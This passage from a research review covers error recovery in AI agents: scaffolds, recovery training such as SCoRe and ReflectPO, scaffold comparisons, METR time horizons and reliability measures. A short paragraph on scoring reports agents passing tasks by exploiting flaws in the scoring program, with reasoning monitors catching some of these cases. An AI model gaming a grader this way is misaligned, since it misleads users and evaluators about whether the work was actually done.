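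| Model and method | DeepPlanning | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ReAct | 10.8 | 62.4 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ACON | 7.8 | 10.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, COMPASS | 6.4 | 48.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ACG | 12.4 | 73.5 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReAct | 6.4 | 68.2 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ACON | 3.1 | 48.4 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, COMPASS | 10.6 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
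| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ACG | 11.7 | 62.7 | 63.3 |

ACG beat ReAct in five of the six comparisons. Its clearest gain was 11 points on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5.6 Luna, but with DeepSeek it scored 5.5 points lower than ReAct on the same benchmark. The differences on SWE-bench Lite are not large compared with the statistical uncertainty of almost three points in each figure. Wang and colleagues did not test the parts of ACG separately, so it is unclear whether the graph itself produced the gains.

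ACON and COMPASS mostly did much worse than plain ReAct. These results are a reason for caution about compressing or managing an agent's history, but they are probably not a fair measure of the two methods. With DeepSeek, about three quarters of ACON's failures on SWE-bench Lite ended without any repair, which may mean that the system did not fit the benchmark. In the same experiment, a reproduction of Task-Decoupled Planning completed only 22.3% of the repairs with GPT-5.6 Luna, although the method had roughly matched ReAct in its designers' tests on other tasks.

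On SWE-bench Lite, ACG raised the median number of model calls from 15 to 29 with GPT-5.6 Luna, but only from 44 to 47 with DeepSeek. ACG's main advantage with DeepSeek may have been that the agent finished its work. Among failed software repairs, 26.2% of ReAct's ended without a patch, compared with 0.9% of ACG's, so nearly all of ACG's failures were finished patches that did not solve the problem.

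## Trained recovery compared with recovery added by scaffolds

Checkpoints, reviewers and memory graphs help a model recover from errors without changing its weights. Developers can also train the model itself to recover, so that it needs less of this help when it runs.

### Why successful examples teach little about recovery

The simplest way to train an agent is imitation. Developers collect successful trajectories and adjust the model's weights so that each recorded action becomes more likely in the situation where it occurred. A flawless trajectory contains no errors, so the model can't learn from it how to recover from one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations never covered, where it may make further errors. Imitation also scores each step separately. Liang, Zhou and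 colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* that it therefore doesn't penalise redundant actions.

Adding failed runs to the training data does not solve the problem by itself. *LEAF* (2026) trained a robot model on both successful and failed runs, labelled each run with its outcome, and asked for a success at test time. The model solved fewer of the training scenes than one trained only on successes, and both did poorly on new scenes. Both models received the same amount of training, so the first saw fewer successes, which may explain part of the difference.

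*RaC* (2025) reports that robots performed better after training on runs that contain both an error and its repair. It also warns that errors staged by people may differ from those a robot makes. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the agent makes its own errors during training, and it earns a reward if it still succeeds.

### SCoRe

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem with single answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved competition mathematics problems and then got a second attempt, without learning whether its first answer was right. These are percentages of all problems:

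| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why imitation did so little. A model trained on a fixed collection of errors became better at correcting those errors but worse at correcting the new ones it made after training. Models also learned to give their best answer first and then leave it almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning had this second problem too, because a model that is right the first time can earn the full reward without correcting anything.

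Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model, so that there are still errors to correct. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, and spoiling a right one subtracts it. Without the bonus, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points, and without the first stage it fell to 2.2.

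The often-quoted improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points and the original model's loss of 11.2. Of this, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe did better on short Python exercises, where another Gemini model went from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. But these are easy conditions for recovery, because a program with access to the right answers supplied the reward during training, each model revised its work only once, and a wrong answer had no lasting effects.

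### ReflectPO, step by step

An agent's errors leave damage, and its reward often arrives only at the end of a long run. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) first measured how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repaired its own errors in simulated tool-use tasks. A second language model judged that 83.7% of the runs contained errors and that the agent had repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps.

ReflectPO trains the agent with reflections that a stronger model writes about its runs:

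1. The agent attempts each training task eight times, and the training program saves the state of the environment after each action.
2. The program looks for points where runs with an identical beginning diverge and end with different rewards. It shows a guide model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the next few steps of a poor run and of another run that did at least as well. The guide writes a hint about what the agent should review.
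3. The program also looks for loops, in which a run repeats the same two actions and gets the same results. The guide describes the repetition and suggests an alternative.
4. The program restores the environment to a point after the questionable steps and adds the hint to what the agent reads. The agent continues to the end of the task and earns a new reward.
5. The program removes the hint and updates the model's weights, so the model learns to produce the recovery without it.

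The training signal depends on how much an action changed the outcome. For an ordinary action, it is the average reward of the runs that took the action minus the average reward of all the runs that reached the same point. For the steps after a hint, it is the reward of the new run minus the reward of the original one. Suppose eight runs reach a point and half succeed. Three choose action A and all succeed, so A gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The other five choose action B and one succeeds, so B gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. If the agent then restarts one of the failed B runs with a hint and succeeds, each new step gets 1 − 0 = 1. The program scales these values before using them.

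Li and Cai tested the agent on BFCL and τ²-bench, two of the environments that SecondChance uses. The rows in the middle of this table add parts of the method to ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | BFCL | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.8 | 33.6 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 43.5 | 35.1 | 41.3 |
| With credit for individual actions | 46.9 | 32.7 | 43.2 |
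| With credit and loop hints | 47.6 | 34.9 | 44.3 |
| With credit and comparison hints | 48.4 | 36.3 | 45.3 |
| Full ReflectPO | 48.1 | 37.4 | 45.4 |

The full method raised the overall score by 5.7 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning contributed 1.7 points, better credit assignment 1.9, and the recovery runs 2.1. Loop hints added almost nothing once the agent had comparison hints. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 33.2 to 36.6.

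In one successful recovery, a user wanted a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan. The agent converted the amount to $2,857.14, but in the same step it set the limit to 20,000. The service accepted this as normal. The agent then noticed that it had entered yuan where the service expected dollars, and set the limit again. The error was silent but easy to undo, because a new limit replaces the old one.

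ReflectPO made such recoveries only slightly more common. It raised the share of wrong steps that the agent repaired by 2.5 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which had hardly changed that share. The agent still left roughly four out of five wrong steps unrepaired. ReflectPO also reduced the number of errors, which probably explains more of the improvement in its scores than the extra repairs do.

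Developers can use the method only where they can save and restore the environment during training. But the restored state includes the effects of the agent's earlier steps, so the agent practises working from a damaged state, whereas a Reflexion agent starts each attempt in a fresh environment.

### Training on runs that keep their mistakes

Imitation can also teach recovery if the examples contain mistakes and the model learns only from the corrections. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, applied this idea to agents that divide the work between a planner and an actor. Each role records the facts it observes, such as the position of a box, in a fixed format. A program compares the two reports and flags contradictions, but does not determine which one is right.

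One of the test environments was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In one failed run, the actor misread a box as being one column further right than it was. It pushed the box right twice, instead of once right and once up as the planner's reading implied, and the box got stuck. The planner and actor contradicted each other at least once in 85% of the failed runs analysed. That figure does not show how many failures the contradictions caused, because a long run gives the two roles many chances to disagree.

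Li and colleagues built their training data either by recording runs in which the planner and actor discussed each contradiction before acting, or by having GPT-5.6-sol rewrite existing ReAct runs to include invented errors and corrections. In both cases, the mistaken replies stayed in the context, but the model learned to imitate only the replies that agreed with the other role's report.

With Qwen3-VL-32B in both roles, training on the recorded runs raised success on Sokoban to 68.4%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary imitation of planner and actor runs. On MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, success rose from 15.8% to 39.7%. The rewritten runs worked almost as well. After training on these, each role's first reports about Sokoban levels were 36.5 to 48.0 percentage points more accurate. Discussion then raised the share of reports that were both consistent and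 correct by only another 2.7 to 5.1 points. As with SCoRe and ReflectPO, the training seems to have prevented more errors than it taught the agents to repair. Prevention also matters more than repair in Sokoban, because agents cannot free a stuck box.

The same comparison of reports can also be used as a scaffold, without any training. It raised the success rate of a pair of GPT-5.6 models on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%, but on 361 ordinary desktop tasks it added at most one percentage point for any of the four models tested.

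### Sentry: lessons that appear only after a failure

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and gives it advice while it works. Before each action, the scaffold checks whether the environment could carry it out. If not, it prompts the agent for a corrected action. If the action is valid, a language model checks the agent's last five steps for stalled progress or for reasoning that the observations do not support. If it finds either, it retrieves up to five lessons about similar failures and adds them to the agent's prompt. Ten steps later, it checks whether the agent has recovered, and stores a new lesson only if it has.

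Reflexion also stores lessons, but keeps them in the prompt throughout the next attempt. Ji and colleagues argue that this can do harm, since advice such as "broaden the search" is useful only when a search has failed. In their test on WebShop with a fixed set of lessons, the average reward (from 0 to 1) was 0.364 when the lessons appeared only after a failure and 0.296 when the agent could also read the full set at any time.

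In the main experiment, Sentry started with no lessons and collected them as it went. The agent and all parts of Sentry ran on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Version | WebShop, average reward | AppWorld, checks passed | SWE-bench Lite, repairs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.170 | 25.6% | 20% |
| Best competing monitor on each benchmark | 0.264 | 27.6% | 24% |
| Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% | 30% |
| Sentry without learning new lessons | 0.295 | 28.9% | |
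| Sentry intervening without checking the need | 0.136 | 23.7% | |

In the last row, an agent that received advice whether or not it had a problem did worse than one that received no help. The SWE-bench Lite result is less certain than the others because it covers only 50 repairs.

Ji and colleagues also copied the agent's state at 200 moments when Sentry was about to give advice, and continued each run with and without the advice. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without. But the final score was higher with the advice in only 74 of the 200 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25. Sentry's own judge classified whether the agent had recovered, and it agreed with human annotators in about 82% of the cases they checked.

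Sentry used 54% more tokens than the agent alone, while a model trained with ReflectPO needs no extra calls when it runs. However, developers can use Sentry with a model whose weights they cannot change. The two methods were tested with different models and on different benchmarks, so it is impossible to say which one gains more. Neither lets an agent undo an action that the environment has made permanent. Sentry's larger gains may reflect a weak starting point, since much of its benefit on WebShop came from correcting invalid actions, which stronger models rarely produce. It did help a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, but Ji and colleagues did not test it with a leading commercial model.

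### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

If strong models already recover well, elaborate scaffolds should add little. Researchers can test this by running the same model in different scaffolds. The first large comparisons found big differences. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran models both in scaffolds designed for one benchmark and in a general-purpose scaffold. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68% of a set of software repairs in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 completed 46% and 12%. A poor scaffold can clearly hold a good model back, but the two scaffolds differed in many ways, so these results do not show how much any recovery method contributed.

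METR, a research organisation that measures agents' time horizons, compared its own scaffolds with commercial coding agents in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct loop and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. Neither commercial product gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. In one run, Claude Code's explicit planning may have hindered the agent, which recognised at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor but submitted it instead of trying another approach.

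The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in real-world use came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models. METR's result is evidence against this for agents that work alone. The evidence is weaker for ordinary use, where a person often checks the work and corrects the agent.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the value of scaffolds. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold with a separate planner, actor and reviewer. Averaged over five models, agents that had met a tool error still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct and 57% with the reviewer scaffold. Scaffold choice made much less difference for GPT-5.5, whose best and worst scaffolds differed by six points.

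These results probably overstate what a reviewer adds to a current model. The ReAct agents had a web browser while the others had a search tool, so the loop was not the only difference. The 28-point gap for Claude also excludes attempts affected by a fault in the provider's software, and counting those attempts as failures halves the gap. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which a separate planner and reviewer may partly replace.

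None of these comparisons shows how much the results would vary if the same scaffold were rerun. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this with seven models and three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and does not manage its context. On 45 software repairs that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 completed between 36 and 38 of the 45 repairs with every scaffold.

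On 391 mostly easier repairs, the same model succeeded 95.1% of the time in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. That difference is small if an agent only needs to succeed most of the time, but reducing failures from 6.9% to 4.9% could be worthwhile for someone who needs near-perfect results. Scaffolds mattered more for some weaker models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached the output limit.

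### What a better model can and cannot replace

Older results also give some support to the view that better models absorb these methods. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on a standard set of software repair tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those of its successors Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some narrowing was likely anyway, since scores near the top of a benchmark have less room to vary.

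A scaffold also has the least to add in software repair, because the agent can run tests and restore damaged files. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more varied command-line tasks in *Finding the Right Fit* and found much larger differences. Claude Opus 5 completed 57.1% of the 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 with the OpenHands scaffold and 30.2% with a leaner one called PI. GPT-6 Astra did better with PI, completing 60.3% of the tasks compared with 49.2% with OpenHands. They scored only one run per task, but chance alone is unlikely to explain Claude's difference of 17 tasks.

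Li and colleagues then examined 192 failures that agents had met during these tasks. The model itself started the response in 180 cases, and it usually succeeded when it diagnosed the fault or made a specific repair. The scaffold mattered mainly because it determined whether the model received any sign of the failure. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so 34 runs stalled on a command that never finished or returned an error. OpenHands had the opposite problem because it stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing action. Only one of the 55 runs it stopped this way scored any points.

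Scaffolds that keep track of the task may also remain useful when the work is too long for a single session. In *FromPitch2Board* (2026), a long simulation of football management, two models did better in each of three full scaffolds than in one that kept no state between calls. The choice of scaffold mattered more than the choice of model. In a separate test, keeping the same session open did not help, so the advantage may not have come from remembering the whole conversation.

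Better models can take over much of the work of diagnosing errors and choosing a new approach, but training can't give a model information that its tools don't return, such as whether a payment went through before the confirmation was lost. Training can also make a model dependent on its scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another, far more than models without that training lost. A developer who trains an agent to recover from errors may therefore have to train it in several scaffolds or keep using the original one.

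## Reliability on tasks that take people hours or days

A score of 60% on a benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR therefore measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For the best agents, this horizon has grown from minutes to about a working week since 2023. But few users would accept a 50% success rate, and most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, so the results may not apply to work that is harder to check.

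### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed people with relevant expertise as they completed a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, then tested agents on the same tasks. The time a task took people predicted the agents' success well. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours.

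For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b).

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t/H)^b must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b).

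In August 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (noted by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong). The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.8, because success declines gradually over a wide range of task lengths. GPT-5 failed some tasks that take people half an hour and completed some that take them a day, so a user who wants a higher success rate has to choose much shorter tasks.

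AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method, discusses an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This figure measures how long tasks take people, so the model might finish such a task much sooner or fail in the first minute.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the continuous version of the simple formula for success over n steps, with human minutes in place of steps. It gives

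P(t) = 2^(−t/H).

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Ord found that this model, with only one fitted number per agent, described METR's data fairly well. He took this to suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

To convert a 50% horizon into an 80% horizon, set 2^(−t/H) equal to 0.8. Then t = H × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32H. For GPT-5, that is 0.32 × 137 minutes, or 44 minutes. The next table applies both curves to GPT-5:

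| Success rate wanted | Task length, METR's curve | Task length, Ord's model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 min |

Both values in the 99% row are extrapolations rather than measurements, because a few tasks with faulty scoring could account for most failures at that level.

METR's curve predicts lower success rates than Ord's model on short tasks and higher ones on long tasks. For a task that takes a person eight hours, METR's curve puts GPT-5's chance of success at 26%, and Ord's model puts it at 9%. If METR's curve is right, the chance of failure per minute of human working time falls as tasks get longer. Agents that repair their errors could produce this pattern, because they could still complete a long task after making a mistake. Ord noticed that people's success rates in METR's data also fell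 more slowly than his model predicts, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern without any recovery. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 4 hours, so Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 77 minutes. The true 80% horizon is about 42 minutes, even though the agent never recovers from an error. The shape of the curve is therefore not evidence of how well agents recover. Measuring recovery requires restarting agents from known errors, as Dokme and colleagues did.

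The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened since GPT-5. METR posts new results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. In *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked why the two horizons had separated after previously rising together. One possible reason is that models have become very good at long tasks with a clear test of success while still failing some short ones. Another is that METR had too few long tasks to determine the slope of the curve precisely. In either case, anyone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five has seen less progress than the 50% horizon suggests.

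### The update of November 2026

By late 2026, the best agents completed so many of METR's tasks that the organisation had to add much longer ones. With the new tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. This is about a tenfold increase each year, with a range from about fivefold to about fiftyfold. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

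Kinniment and colleagues also found that models did worse on costlier tasks, and showed worse judgement than human experts where clear, fast feedback is missing. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's staff scored. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

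An agent that designs an evaluation gets no error message, and might learn that the design was poor only after researchers had spent weeks using it. A lack of feedback also makes training harder, because reinforcement learning needs some way to score each attempt. The models may therefore be weak at judgement partly because developers have had less feedback to train them on, and partly because the models get less feedback during the task. METR's results don't separate these two explanations.

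The same division appears in METR's (2026) test of a single model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, partly because it did well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where an agent can measure after every change whether training has become faster. But METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

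### How uncertain the horizons are

Human times are the weakest part of the data for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, used 228 tasks, of which 31 took people an estimated eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The update also showed how much the choice of tasks matters, because METR re-estimated the same models on a revised set:

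| Model | Earlier tasks, 50% horizon | Revised tasks, 50% horizon | 95% interval, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% when METR added tasks to its test suite, though the model had not changed. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

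Time-horizon estimates become less certain when a model can do nearly every task in the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, lower than METR's first estimate, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that the test was nearly saturated. If an agent fails only a few of the longest tasks, a different result on two or three of them can change its estimated horizon by many hours.

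ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, raises a statistical objection to how METR estimates human task times. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact, even when a task had only a few attempts. This leaves out failed attempts, although a person giving up after ten hours is evidence that a task is long. When ErnestScribbler included them, the estimated task lengths increased and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

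The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these analyses, since an error that affects every task equally shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models would be the most affected. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

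Cheating also complicates scoring, because an agent may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that automated monitoring of GPT-5's reasoning detected many such cases. METR has to decide whether to count these runs as successes or failures. If a model passes half of the tasks at some length and a tenth of those passes are cheats, counting the cheats as failures lowers its success rate from 50% to 45%. If the odds of success fall by the same proportion at every length, GPT-5's horizon would shrink by 22%. Claude Opus 4.6's would shrink by 32% because its curve is flatter.

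A user who sees only the finished program will usually not notice that the agent cheated. Monitoring the agent's reasoning can reveal some of these cases.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

A company can also estimate success on the work that its employees give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, does this for the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention:

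| Time a person would need (estimated) | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks in seven months and nearly tripled on the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the increase doesn't measure the improvement in the models alone.

These rates fall more slowly with length than Ord's model predicts. If typical tasks in the two groups take three hours and six hours, then with a constant hazard, an agent that completes 46% of the shorter tasks should complete 0.46², or 21%, of the longer ones. The October estimate was 35%. For March, the prediction is 5% and the estimate was 13%. Recovery from errors could explain the difference, but so could the researchers' choices. Researchers handing over a day's work will probably pick a task that suits an agent,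 and may explain it more carefully.

Success also depended on the type of work. OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. Monitoring gives the agent continual measurements, and a false alarm is easy to withdraw, which may explain part of the gap. But the two kinds of work also differ in length and difficulty.

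People fixed many of the problems that the agents could not. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier report, published in September, had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI points out that the September success charts left out cases with an uncertain outcome. If many of those cases were unnoticed failures, the charts overstated the success rate.

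A researcher who steps in after an hour acts as the agent's verifier and replanner. This can save a lot of time even if the agent completes only a third of long tasks alone, as long as the researcher can quickly tell when it has gone wrong.

### Naam's argument and the replies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that data of this kind contradict the time horizons. He starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Some forecasters use a model's score on this index to predict its METR horizon. Naam then uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which agents inside those companies succeed 80% of the time, and divides the predicted horizon by this estimate.

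For the same models, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons at 80% success would therefore be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

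His explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. METR's weaker results on judgement support this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also supports it, reporting that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard expected of an employee on real tasks from Epoch AI.

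Critics replied that the index might be the wrong basis for the comparison, and that Anthropic, whose internal figures Naam did not have, might be far ahead. Neither reply explains why OpenAI's own models did so much worse on OpenAI's own tasks. A better explanation is that researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work. They may keep simple jobs that take less time to do than to describe. People who know a codebase well may also need much less time than the strangers a benchmark pays. Both would make the internal horizon look shorter.

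Changes in which tasks people delegate can also hide progress. Suppose that agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and that a fifth of the tasks they receive are hard. Their overall success rate is 50%. Six months later, they succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, but researchers trust them more, so half of the tasks they receive are now hard. The overall rate is 55%, a rise of five points, although the agents have improved by 20 points on both kinds of task.

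The objection about impossible tasks matters most for an 80% horizon. A researcher may ask for an experiment that cannot work, or forget to give the agent access to a file. Suppose an agent follows Ord's model with a half-life of ten hours, and 15% of its tasks are impossible at every length. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it has to complete 94% of the possible tasks, so its 80% horizon falls from 3.2 hours to 52 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only from 10 hours to 7.7. If 20% of its tasks are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

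The gap is still wide at 50%, where impossible tasks matter less. OpenAI's October estimate for tasks of two to four hours was 46%, which puts the internal 50% horizon at very roughly two or three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's researchers used several models during that time, but measurement error in the human times would have to be far larger than ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 to explain the gap.

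Naam is therefore right that a METR horizon of a week does not mean that an agent can replace a person for a week of ordinary research. His data give weaker support to the claim that agents improve slowly, since the mix of tasks can change as fast as the agents do. An impossible task still counts as a failure for the person who assigned it, unless the agent quickly reports that it can't be done.

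### Succeeding every time

A time horizon averages over tasks and attempts. Someone who uses an agent for the same job every day also needs to know whether it will succeed tomorrow because it succeeded today. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
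|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, steps and cost | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Reworded instructions, injected faults, altered data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | A confidence rating after each run |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | A language model that looks for violations |

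Researchers often measure repeated success with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n runs of a task succeeded, the usual estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10.

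Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass^5, the rate at which an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. If one agent always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^5 is 80%. If another has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The first agent is also easier to manage, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

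Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on the GAIA questions and on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Many agents completed a task on some runs and failed it on others, even where the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness in the model's word choice. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order.

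Recent models estimated their average chance of success more accurately and broke fewer rules on τ-bench, although errors in charges and refunds were still the most common violations. On GAIA, they got no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts, failed logins and malformed responses, each with a 20% probability, and most models coped well. This does not necessarily contradict the low recovery rates in ToolMaze, because many of these faults resemble the explicit, temporary ones that agents also handled well there. The models had more trouble with reworded instructions, which produce no error message.

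The finding that reliability barely rose depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define it. They wanted measures that don't simply repeat accuracy, so their score for the consistency of outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

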